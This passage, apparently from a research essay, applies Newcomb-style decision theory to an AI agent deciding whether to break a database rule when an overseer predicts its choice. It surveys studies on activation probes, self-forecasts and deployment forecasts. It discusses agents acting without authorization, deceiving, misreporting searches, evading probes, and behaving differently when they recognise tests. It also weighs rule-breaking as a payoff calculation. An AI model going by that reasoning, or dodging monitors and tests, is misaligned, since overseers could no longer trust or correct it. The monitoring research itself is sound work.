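Anyone who reads an AUROC of 0.95 as "right 95% of the time" therefore underestimates the error rate by more than half. Real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width, but a weaker guarantee holds for any distribution. If no cutoff has an informativeness above j, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − j)²/2. An AUROC of 0.95 thus guarantees a cutoff with a balanced accuracy of at least 84%, and any AUROC above 0.595 guarantees a cutoff informative enough for the database job.

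These figures are for the best cutoff, but an overseer may have good reason to use another. A cautious company might want to withhold permissions from 99% of rule-breakers. Under the normal model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would then also refuse half the compliant agents, and its informativeness would fall from 0.76 to 0.49. If the saving were worth half the benefit, the stricter cutoff would change EDT's recommendation from complying to breaking the rule, even with the same probe. An agent therefore needs to know the cutoff, or the hit rates it produces, as well as the AUROC.

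### Whether the average applies to one agent

Studies measure hit rates over many runs, but an agent chooses in a single run. William Bamberger, an economist among Gardner's correspondents, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of people who take one box and people who take two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick thought this raised the real difficulty of how to calculate the probabilities for an individual. A causal theorist says an individual always gets s more by breaking the rule. An evidential theorist can accept Bamberger's point about averages and still compare the choices using the agent's own probabilities instead of the group's. Lewis set up the threshold this way, with t and u as the agent's degrees of belief that the prediction is right given each choice.

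An agent's own figures can differ from the average if it knows something relevant about itself. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time and uses two equally common categories. Each participant belongs to a private category that the predictor knows nothing about. Participants have no idea how people in any of the categories tend to choose. Someone whose private category includes 80% of people should think the predictor is about 73% likely to be right about them. For someone in the other 20%, the figure is 56%, just above the 55% needed in the database job. Neal's participant who puts the chance of a full box at 77% after taking one box and 71% after taking two has an informativeness of 0.06. This is too low for the database job but sixty times what Newcomb's original sums require.

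When the saving is small relative to the benefit, an agent would need to be very confident that it was an exception before that possibility changed EDT's advice. Suppose an overseer correctly predicts 90% of ordinary agents, whichever way they choose, but its predictions about a few exceptions are unrelated to what they do. If an agent thinks it has a probability e of being an exception, and its choice is no evidence about whether it is, the informativeness for that agent is 0.8 × (1 − e). In the database job, EDT's advice changes when this falls below 0.1, so the agent would have to be more than 87.5% sure that it is an exception. The threshold is 99.875% with Newcomb's sums, and 37.5% when the saving is half the benefit.

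Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, derives the threshold from what the agent knows about itself. The agent thinks it will comply with probability p. The overseer starts from the same prior beliefs, has all the agent's data and more, and forms its own probability that the agent will comply. It then grants the permissions with exactly that probability, as if tossing a biased coin. The agent doesn't know the overseer's figure, but it can estimate how much the figure might vary, which Hoang measures by its variance, σ². Hoang proves that the agent's chance of having the permissions is p + σ²/p if it complies and p − σ²/(1 − p) if it breaks the rule. The gap between these is the informativeness, so evidential reasoning favours complying when

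σ²/(p(1 − p)) ≥ s/b.

If the two sides are equal, the two choices are equally good. The denominator, p(1 − p), is the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. The fraction is therefore the share of that uncertainty that the agent expects the overseer's extra data to remove. If the overseer has no extra data, σ² is 0 and the agent should break the rule whatever the payoffs.

For example, take an agent that thinks it equally likely to comply or break the rule. If it expects the overseer's figure to be either 90% or 10%, the informativeness is 0.64. If it expects either 60% or 40%, the informativeness is only 0.04, which is too low for EDT to recommend complying in the database job. This is partly because the overseer uses a biased coin. An overseer with the same data who simply predicted the likelier choice would be right 60% of the time. The informativeness would then be 0.2, which is high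 enough for EDT to recommend complying. The way the overseer acts on a forecast can therefore matter as much as the quality of the forecast.

Hoang's result assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. When each has information that the other lacks, Hoang expects the same general pattern to hold but does not prove it.

### When announcing the accuracy changes it

An agent can apply the threshold only if it knows the hit rates, but telling it the hit rates may change how it chooses. In the worst case Neal describes, people who hear that a predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that limits it to 65%. If the predictor then announces 65%, they might change again, lowering the limit to 60%, and so on down to 50%. An announced accuracy is self-consistent if the predictor can achieve it with people who believe it. In this case only 50% is self-consistent, so EDT would not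 recommend taking one box after any honest announcement.

Neal doubts that people would behave like this. They may well take both boxes more often when they think the predictor is less accurate, but there is little reason to expect them to become harder to predict. The one experiment Neal discusses in detail doesn't settle the matter. Shafir and Tversky told their 40 participants that a program had been right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers, an informativeness of 0.75. The program didn't exist. They later found that a simple rule based on each person's earlier answers would have been right about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The announced accuracy was not self-consistent with that rule, though Neal thinks that repeatedly adjusting the announced accuracy might have led to a lower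 figure that was.

For AI agents, the threshold can make some prediction accuracies impossible. Suppose half the agents on the database job reason by EDT and half by CDT, and none knows how it will choose until it finishes deliberating. The overseer has a probe that tells the two kinds apart with accuracy R, and announces R truthfully. If R is 80%, the EDT agents comply, the CDT agents break the rule, and the overseer is right about 80% of each. But if R is 54%, which is below the 55% threshold, the EDT agents break the rule too. The probe still labels about half the agents compliant, so it is right only half the time. In this population, no accuracy between 50% and 55% is self-consistent.

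A real population would probably include agents that reason less consistently, which would blur this gap. But if an overseer measures hit rates on agents that don't know about the prediction and then announces those rates, the rates may change. The overseer would have to measure them again on agents that have heard the announcement.

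## Prediction from an AI's internal states

A company that runs an AI agent can record the agent's activations while it reads the job description and search them for signs of what it will do. Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Their predictions ranged from nearly perfect to barely better than chance, depending on the kind of choice and how far the model had got in its reasoning.

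### How a linear probe works

For every token it processes, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = w · x + c.

Here x is the model's list at one layer and one token, w is the probe's list of weights, and c is a constant. A standard function then turns the score into a probability.

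To train the probe, researchers run the model on many tasks, save x each time, and label it with what the model went on to do. They then adjust w and c, but not the model itself, until the scores separate the two kinds of run as well as possible. Finally, they test the probe on tasks they left out of training. A simpler method averages x over each kind of run and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe measures how far a new x extends along it.

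A probe picks up any pattern that accompanies the choice, whatever that pattern represents. A probe that predicts rule-breaking in the database job might be detecting something like an intention, the model's belief about what the rule forbids, or a feature of the job description that tends to go with rule-breaking.

### Forecasts made before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model would call an external tool or respond without one. They used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test questions. In the first set, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no available tool can help. They built the second from the BFCL benchmark by mixing requests that a tool can solve with requests that no available tool fits. They trained separate probes for different layers and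 for nine points in each run, starting just before the first reasoning token.

At the best layer, the earliest probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Performance then dropped, reached a low point about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The early and final readings agreed more than 80% of the time. The first reading therefore usually predicted the outcome, but it may have been wrong in a sizeable minority of cases.

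The researchers also tested whether the pattern they had found influences the choice. They computed the average difference in internal states between tool and no-tool runs before reasoning began, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model was working. This technique, called steering, flipped 7–79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the When2Call cases where it otherwise would not have, and stopped 49% of the calls it would have made. For GLM-Z1-9B, the strongest setting flipped between 11% and 79% of choices. Steering with an unrelated pattern of similar size flipped none.

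The written reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. A user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

This is good evidence that the pattern affects what the model does, but it doesn't show that the model had decided before reasoning. The steering continued while the model wrote, so it altered the later reasoning as well as the starting point. The high AUROC is also limited evidence, because in both benchmarks the request and the list of tools largely determine the right response. A probe could score well by detecting that no tool fits, information that is also available to the model.

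Forecasts of other choices have been less accurate. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) predicted five small models' yes-or-no answers before the models began reasoning. AUROCs were at least 0.81, and mostly above 0.9, on three of the four tasks. They were 0.69–0.88 on the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Its non-linear probes predicted, before any reasoning, whether the hint would change the model's answer, with AUROCs of 0.65–0.82.

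The study closest to the database job is *The Agent Knew*, by Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026). They built pairs of agent tasks that differed in only one fact, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a critical action. In one task, an agent trying to cut a cloud bill learns that another team has reserved the server cluster it is about to shut down. A probe applied to four models immediately after they read the decisive fact predicted whether they would act without authorization, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Two methods that read the agent's text did worse, at about 0.55.

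The table converts these figures into informativeness with the equal-variance normal model, assuming the best cutoff.

| Study | What the probe forecast | AUROC | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model calls a tool | Above 0.90 | Above 0.64 |
| Cox and colleagues, logical deduction | A yes-or-no answer | 0.69–0.88 | 0.27–0.59 |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Whether a hint changes the answer | 0.65–0.82 | 0.21–0.48 |
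| Fayyazi and colleagues | Whether the agent acts without authorization | 0.58 | 0.11 |

All four informativeness values are above the 0.1 that EDT requires in the database job, but the last is only slightly above it. The margin of error on its AUROC runs from 0.553 to 0.608, and the lower figure gives an informativeness of about 0.08, which is below the requirement.

The conversion agrees with the one study here that reports both accuracy and AUROC, although that study predicted success rather than a choice. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem after it had written just four tokens of reasoning. The AUROC was 0.84 and the accuracy was 76%, which is the accuracy the normal model gives for that AUROC.

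### Forecasts made during the reasoning

Accuracy usually improves once the model has reasoned. In Fayyazi and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.94 when the agent had finished reasoning about its next step but had not yet written the command. With a fixed cutoff, the probe flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of the same actions when they were authorized. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a smaller gain for GPT-OSS-20B. A probe identified the model's next action 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing.

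In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether seven reasoning models would give harmful replies. Probes that combined activations from the whole prompt and the reasoning reached AUROCs of up to 0.97. Single-token probes averaged 0.72 because their readings varied widely from one token to the next.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, measured how undecided a model still was at each point in its reasoning. They stopped four models after each sentence, let each one finish ten times from there, and counted the outcomes. The choices included refusing a request, following an instruction hidden in a document, and siding with a user who was wrong. Probes of the models' internal states identified the more likely outcome with 64–91% accuracy. Probes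 trained on finished answers did worse, so recognizing a behaviour in text is a different task from forecasting it.

### A readable answer may not be a decision

A model that is about to write a word must already have the information needed to write it, so a probe that seems to have found the model's decision might only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at moments when it was about to name a candidate it would later reject. They trained one probe to identify that candidate and another to identify the model's final answer.

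The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from just before it named a different candidate, the next name changed to that candidate in 70% of cases. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing.

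The result was reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Its final answer was much easier to read from its internal states than the next option it would mention, and was readable even before it had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues could not say what caused the reversal.

Their warning applies most directly to readings taken at the end of reasoning, when the next thing the model writes may be the choice itself. *Why2Speak* (2026) raises the related problem that late activations may copy information from the reasoning the model has just written. Neither problem explains the early readings of Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the model was about to start reasoning, not call a tool, so those readings are more likely to reflect the prompt.

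An overseer who only wants accurate forecasts doesn't need to know whether a probe detects a decision or something correlated with it. EDT doesn't depend on this distinction either, as long as the forecast comes early enough and the hit rates hold for the agent in question. The distinction does matter for FDT and for predicting how further reasoning will affect the decision.

### Whether later reasoning can change the choice

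When Kortukov and colleagues ran models ten times on each prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced more than one outcome, depending on the model and the behaviour. The prompt alone did not determine the choice in those cases. For one prompt, the model had a 70% chance of complying with the user's request if its response began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance if it began "Alright, so I need to".

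This limits the accuracy of any forecast made before the model reasons. If every open prompt were a toss-up, an overseer who knew the model's policy perfectly would be right 88.5% of the time where 23% of prompts are open, and 56% of the time where 88% are. The real limits are probably higher, because on many open prompts the model is more likely to make one choice than the other.

Models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning short at each sentence and asked for an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, after 13–23% of the reasoning for a Gemma model and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning up to that sentence, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of the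 numbers after it. They studied only problems where reasoning improved the answer, which excludes cases the model could settle immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found such cases in two much larger models, whose answers to easy factual questions were readable very early. Answers to hard science questions depended more on the reasoning.

A model's choice to deceive can settle even later in its reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four models in situations where deception would help them, such as selling a car with hidden defects, without telling them to deceive. At many points in the reasoning, they resampled the rest 50 times. In 16–58% of the deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. On average, that sentence came 57–67% of the way through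 the reasoning.

Reasoning can also overturn an answer that a probe could predict at the start. Cox and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. Every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though early probes were almost perfect on that task. A high early AUROC therefore means that a probe can predict the answer a model's reasoning normally leads to, but the model may answer differently if its reasoning changes.

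### What the experiments leave out

In the database job, the model faces a high-stakes choice, is told that a probe has already predicted what it will do, and gets a payoff that depends on the prediction. None of these experiments tested that situation, so hit rates from their ordinary tasks might not carry over to it.

Fayyazi and colleagues came closest, in a version where they told agents that a safety monitor reviewed their reasoning and every tool call. Forecasts of whether these agents would lie in their reports about unauthorized actions had an AUROC of 0.545, compared with 0.674 without the notice. But this version had only 47 episodes, too few to show that the notice caused the difference. The notice also mentioned only monitoring, not a prediction already made.

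The choices were mostly tool calls, quiz answers and replies to test prompts. Even the unauthorized actions used simulated tools. Apart from the two large models that Boppana and colleagues studied, most of the models had no more than about 32 billion weights.

A probe may also fail on a new kind of task. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on one set of harmful requests and tested them on another, the AUROC was 0.875 for one model but 0.307 for a second, whose probe ranked most pairs of replies in the wrong order. An agent might also learn to evade a probe by changing its activations. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test this, but they cite other work in which models learned to evade probes.

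### The causal structure

A probe applied before the agent reasons reads an early stage of the process that produces the choice. Two causal paths lead from that stage:

- early activations → reasoning → choice
- early activations → probe reading → permissions

The early activations cause both the choice and the permissions. The steering experiments support the link from activations to choice, at least for tool calls. The choice doesn't affect the reading, so an unexpected turn in the agent's reasoning makes the prediction wrong but doesn't change it.

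If the overseer waits until the agent has reasoned, it is doing ordinary monitoring, because the agent's thinking helps to cause the reading. In Fayyazi and colleagues' results, the reading with an AUROC of 0.94 comes too late for a Newcomb-like problem, and the one taken before the agent has considered the decisive fact has an AUROC of only 0.58. Tool calls are closer to a Newcomb-like problem because the early reading was already accurate, although much of that accuracy may come from the prompt.

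Before a model writes its first token, its activations depend only on its weights and its input. If the company runs the same agent on an identical job a thousand times, the probe therefore gives essentially the same reading in every run, even if random sampling leads the agent to comply in some and break the rule in others. Across these runs, the agent's choice carries no information about the reading. A probe can have a high AUROC across different jobs and still be unable to predict in which of these runs the agent will break the rule.

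The agent's choice can still give it evidence about what the probe predicted, because the agent doesn't know how its weights respond to this particular job. If it finds itself complying, that suggests that its policy here favours compliance and that the probe predicted this. The relevant hit rates are those for jobs and models that the agent can't distinguish from its own case. Accuracy on a mixture of easy and varied prompts can greatly overstate these rates. Fayyazi and colleagues compared runs only within the same model and type of task, so their figures are more relevant than most.

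### What the agent can know, and what CDT and EDT recommend

An agent can't normally calculate the probe's reading, but it may be able to guess it. At the end of the agent's reasoning, methods that read only text did about as well as Fayyazi and colleagues' probe, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94. The agent can read the same text. If that text reveals everything relevant that the probe detects, it screens off the choice from the reading, as the tickle defence requires. Just after the decisive fact appeared, neither the probe nor the text-only methods predicted much, so the agent would probably have little basis for a guess either.

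If the overseer takes the reading before the agent deliberates, CDT still recommends breaking the rule, even though the early activations help cause the choice. Steering those activations could change both the choice and the permissions, but the agent chooses only its act, and its earlier state is already fixed by then.

Under EDT, complying would be better by about 54 if an AUROC of 0.90 applied to the agent's own case, but by only about 1 if the AUROC were 0.58. Both figures assume that the agent knows neither the reading nor how often it complies on exactly this job.

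### Why FDT needs to know what the probe reads

An FDT agent asks what else would be different if its decision procedure had a different output. Suppose the early activations contain a rough version of the agent's comparison between the burden of the justifications and the value of the permissions. The reading is then an intermediate result of the calculation that produces the choice. If the procedure had ended in breaking the rule, the reading would probably have been different, so FDT treats the permissions as partly dependent on the procedure's output. FDT recommends complying if that dependence is strong enough, given the payoffs.

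Suppose the probe has learned that agents break rules more often when the job description is long. The description's length doesn't depend on what the agent's decision procedure concludes, so FDT ignores any correlation between the choice and the probe's reading across many jobs. It recommends breaking the rule, just as it recommends smoking in the lesion example.

It may be hard to tell whether a real probe reads an agent's decision procedure or only an input to it. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their probe reads whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized. When attackers planted instructions signed in the user's name, the agents took them as genuine, and the probe did not react. Two agents could both believe that skipping a justification is against the rules and still differ on whether to skip it, so to that extent the probe reads an input to the decision rather than the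 decision procedure.

Steering can't settle the matter by itself. It shows that a pattern influences the choice, but the craving in the smoking example also influences the choice, and FDT doesn't treat a craving as a model of the agent's reasoning. A more useful experiment would give the same job description to two agents with the same beliefs about the rule, one trained to reason causally and the other evidentially. If the probe gave the same reading for both before they reasoned, but one then complied and the other broke the rule, the probe would not be detecting the difference in their decision procedures. FDT would then recommend breaking the rule, as CDT does.

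## Prediction from past behaviour and test results

An overseer who can't record an agent's activations can still look at how similar agents have behaved. If 90% of them complied on earlier jobs, the overseer can predict that this one will too. This requires no theory of how the agent makes its choice. But all agents of the same type get the same prediction, and it is only useful if they still behave much as they did before.

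### Predicting by type

Neal illustrates this with a predictor who is right about 77% of people, whichever way they choose. Applied to the database job, the example has 1,000 agents of two types. Type A agents comply 5% of the time and type B agents 55%.

| | Comply | Break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type A (800 agents) | 40 | 760 |
| Type B (200 agents) | 110 | 90 |

The obvious method of predicting the more common choice for each type gives hit rates of 73% and 89%, as before. Neal wants the two rates to be equal, so that the predictor can announce a single accuracy, and this requires some randomness. If the overseer predicts "comply" with probability p for type A and probability r for type B, the hit rates are

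t = (40p + 110r)/150

u = (760(1 − p) + 90(1 − r))/850.

The highest value at which they are equal is 0.770, with r = 1 and p = 0.139, so the overseer predicts compliance for every type B agent and for about one in seven type A agents, picked at random.

A real company would have little reason to do this. It would grant permissions to about 311 agents, of whom only 116 comply, whereas the obvious method grants them to 200, of whom 110 comply. Under EDT, an agent that doesn't know its type should comply either way.

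A single fact about an agent can make predictions very accurate. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of people belong to a category in which 40% take one box and 60% take both. Everyone outside the category takes both. The predictor forecasts one box for a random 94% of the category and two boxes for everyone else. These forecasts are correct for 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers, even though most people in the category take both boxes.

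Predicting from many facts at once is harder, because twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories. Neal estimates that a predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the choices in each category. A statistical model that allows the attributes and the choice to interact only in pairs has only 231 parameters. An AI company could make similar predictions from the model version, the kind of task and the tools available, and it can collect runs far more cheaply than anyone can recruit people.

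### One prediction for everyone

Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which everyone gets the same prediction. The predictor uses a sample to estimate q, the share of a population that would take one box. If q is above one half, the predictor puts the million in every opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants know that q is either R or 1 − R, for example 80% or 20%, but not which.

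AI oversight could easily take this form. A company might test a new model on a sample of database jobs and then grant wide permissions to every agent that runs on it, provided most of the sample complied. Nobody examines the individual agent, so it may seem odd that the agent's choice could be evidence about its permissions. But the agent belongs to the population that the company sampled. If it considers itself typical and starts with even odds on the two values of q, Bayes' rule gives

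P(q = R | agent complies) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

With R at 80%, the agent should put the chance that it has the permissions at 80% if it complies and 20% if it doesn't. Under EDT, complying is worth 80 and breaking the rule is worth 30. CDT recommends breaking the rule, as usual, and Neal uses the impersonal problem to argue that breaking it is right.

Measured hit rates are misleading here. If the company predicted "comply" for everyone, it was right about every compliant agent and wrong about every rule-breaker, so t is 1, u is 0 and the informativeness is zero. If it predicted "break the rule" for everyone, t and u swap and the informativeness is still zero. But for an agent that doesn't know which prediction the company made, the informativeness is 0.6. The probabilities in the threshold formula must therefore be the agent's own, which can differ greatly from the frequencies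 in its population.

It is hard to see what links one person's choice to everyone else's. Neal imagines a population of Torontonians who might share a climate, some genes or a book from a local shop, any of which could affect how they reason. Agents running on the same model have an obvious link, because they have the same weights. They also have better reason than people to consider themselves typical. Neal suggests that a predictor working with people should choose a population that participants know little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

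The evidence quickly weakens if the agent knows how others chose. Suppose it initially considers every value of q equally likely. Its chance of having the permissions is then 75% if it complies and 25% if it doesn't. If it learns that eight of ten earlier agents complied, the figures become 98% and 93%. This gap of five percentage points is too small for EDT to recommend complying in the database job.

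People can be badly wrong about what others do. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first wasn't puzzled that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could be right 90% of the time, because he wrongly assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes.

### An experiment with people

Shafir and Tversky's experiment is the best-known attempt to put people in this position. Participants first answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program then supposedly analysed their answers. In the final problem, one box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing, and 65% of participants took only the second box.

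At the accuracy the experimenters announced, the expected value under EDT was 230 points for taking one box and 62.5 for taking both. About two-thirds of the participants took one box, as EDT recommends. But there was no real predictor, and the large prize was worth only about a dollar. Neal points out that participants may have cared about something other than the money and had little reason to think for long or to question the announced accuracy.

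Shafir and Tversky found that some participants defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they knew what the other player had done, whichever it was, but cooperated if they didn't know. They called this "quasi-magical thinking" and did not conclude that people reason evidentially. They suggested that the same thinking might also explain why people take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The rule fitted afterwards is better evidence of predictability. Its hit rates of about 70% give an informativeness of 0.41. With these payoffs, 0.08 is enough for EDT to recommend one box, so the rule could do much worse with new people and still be informative enough.

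### Asking models what they would do

An overseer could also ask the agent whether it will comply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well such answers predict behaviour. They used nine evaluations of conduct such as lying under pressure, breaking policies and sycophancy, which here meant abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They divided each evaluation into conditions, such as different school subjects, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. They also collected forecasts of these rates and calculated their correlation with the measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the forecast and measured rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

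| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model's forecast, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's forecast about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about capable AI agents in general, given the same items | 0.28 |
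| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same items | 0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' descriptions of themselves barely matched their behaviour. Seeing the test items made their answers more accurate, but they did just as well when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text, and little knowledge of their own tendencies. The three frontier models they tested showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

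The self-reports were also too favourable. For harmful behaviours, models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, in any subject. An overseer should therefore not be reassured when an agent says it will follow a rule.

An outside model also used a model's record better than the model itself did. This fits a comparison by Hoang, who notes that large institutions often hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions.

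The best forecasts were based on the behaviour of other models, which supports predicting by type. But their success varied widely. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and −0.09 on one of the two tests of whether agents follow policies. The database job is more like the policy test. Models vary more in this kind of behaviour, so an overseer would need records of the particular model.

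Records of an agent's past behaviour may be of little use if they come from situations somewhat different from the one being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from a description of each condition and observed how the tested models behaved in them. This was the most expensive method they tried, and its average correlation was only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 on an evaluation of harmful conduct by agents.

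### Why a correlation is not a hit rate

These correlations can't be used in the threshold formula, which requires the chance of a favourable prediction given each choice. A correlation of 0.28 does not mean that the informativeness is 0.28 or that the forecasts are right 64% of the time.

Suppose an overseer forecasts exactly how often agents comply on each of two equally common kinds of job. If the rates are 90% and 10%, predicting the more common choice for each kind gives hit rates of 90% and an informativeness of 0.8. If they are 51% and 49%, the hit rates are 51% and the informativeness is 0.02. The correlation between forecast and measured rates is 1 in both cases, but under EDT an agent should comply only in the first, and only if it doesn't know which kind of job it has.

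Correlation also doesn't detect errors that shift every forecast by the same amount. If an overseer forecasts compliance rates of 1%, 2% and 3% when the true rates are 81%, 82% and 83%, the forecasts correlate perfectly with the true rates, but the overseer would withhold permissions from every agent. To get usable hit rates, researchers would have to record a prediction for each run and count how often the predictions were right for each choice.

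### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Some earlier results were more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as whether they would name an even number or choose the option that brings more wealth. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

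Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use but an outsider can't. When they changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its forecasts matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, although nobody had trained it to forecast the new behaviour. They suggest that a model might simulate its response internally and then identify the property it was asked to predict.

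The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models could not predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a challenge from a user would change their answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%. These failures matter for the database job because the agent may reason at length before it chooses.

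Later work disputed the interpretation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself better just because no other model is as similar to it. They compared 21 models, including near-identical ones that differed only in their random starting values. A model's answers about grammar and word choice matched its own internal probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. The experiment used different tasks and no special training, so it doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models, using two small models and asking how changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour. It found no advantage for self-prediction.

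Other recent results suggest the opposite. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make a decision and explain it, then had other models predict their decisions in similar cases. Seeing the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4–11 percentage points. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some privileged access to how they decide. But 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the men and women in the scenario changed places.

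In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested self-knowledge more directly by adding patterns representing particular concepts to models' activations. The best models noticed and named the added concept about 20% of the time. They therefore have some access to their internal states, but Lindsey calls it highly unreliable.

In the earlier example, the tickle defence changed EDT's advice only if an agent could read its own disposition with more than 99% accuracy. Llama predicted its response to a challenge with only 74.5% accuracy, and an outsider did just as well. Current models therefore seem unlikely to escape a Newcomb-like problem through introspection alone. An agent could still guess a forecast by type from what it knows about AI agents in general, because the overseer relies on the same shared tendencies.

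### Forecasts checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared forecasts of models' behaviour with their behaviour in deployment. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of responses that showed a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast, then measured the same behaviour in real use after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments.

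Across 60 comparisons, forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation this high is easier to reach when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, because a forecast can then be several times too high or too low without lowering the correlation much. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better where rates changed substantially.

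The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Even a perfect forecast of such a rate would tell an overseer almost nothing about a particular response. An overseer who never predicted calculator hacking would be right 99.96% of the time, but their predictions would have an informativeness of zero. Rate forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model. To create a Newcomb-like problem for a single agent, they would have to differ between cases that the agent can't tell apart, or determine a decision about all agents that the agent can't guess.

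### When a model recognizes a test

A model's behaviour depends on its input, and tests often look different from real work. If a model can tell them apart, it can follow a rule in tests and break it elsewhere. Test results would then measure only how the model behaves in tests, and repeating the same tests would only make that measurement more precise.

Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked which came from tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

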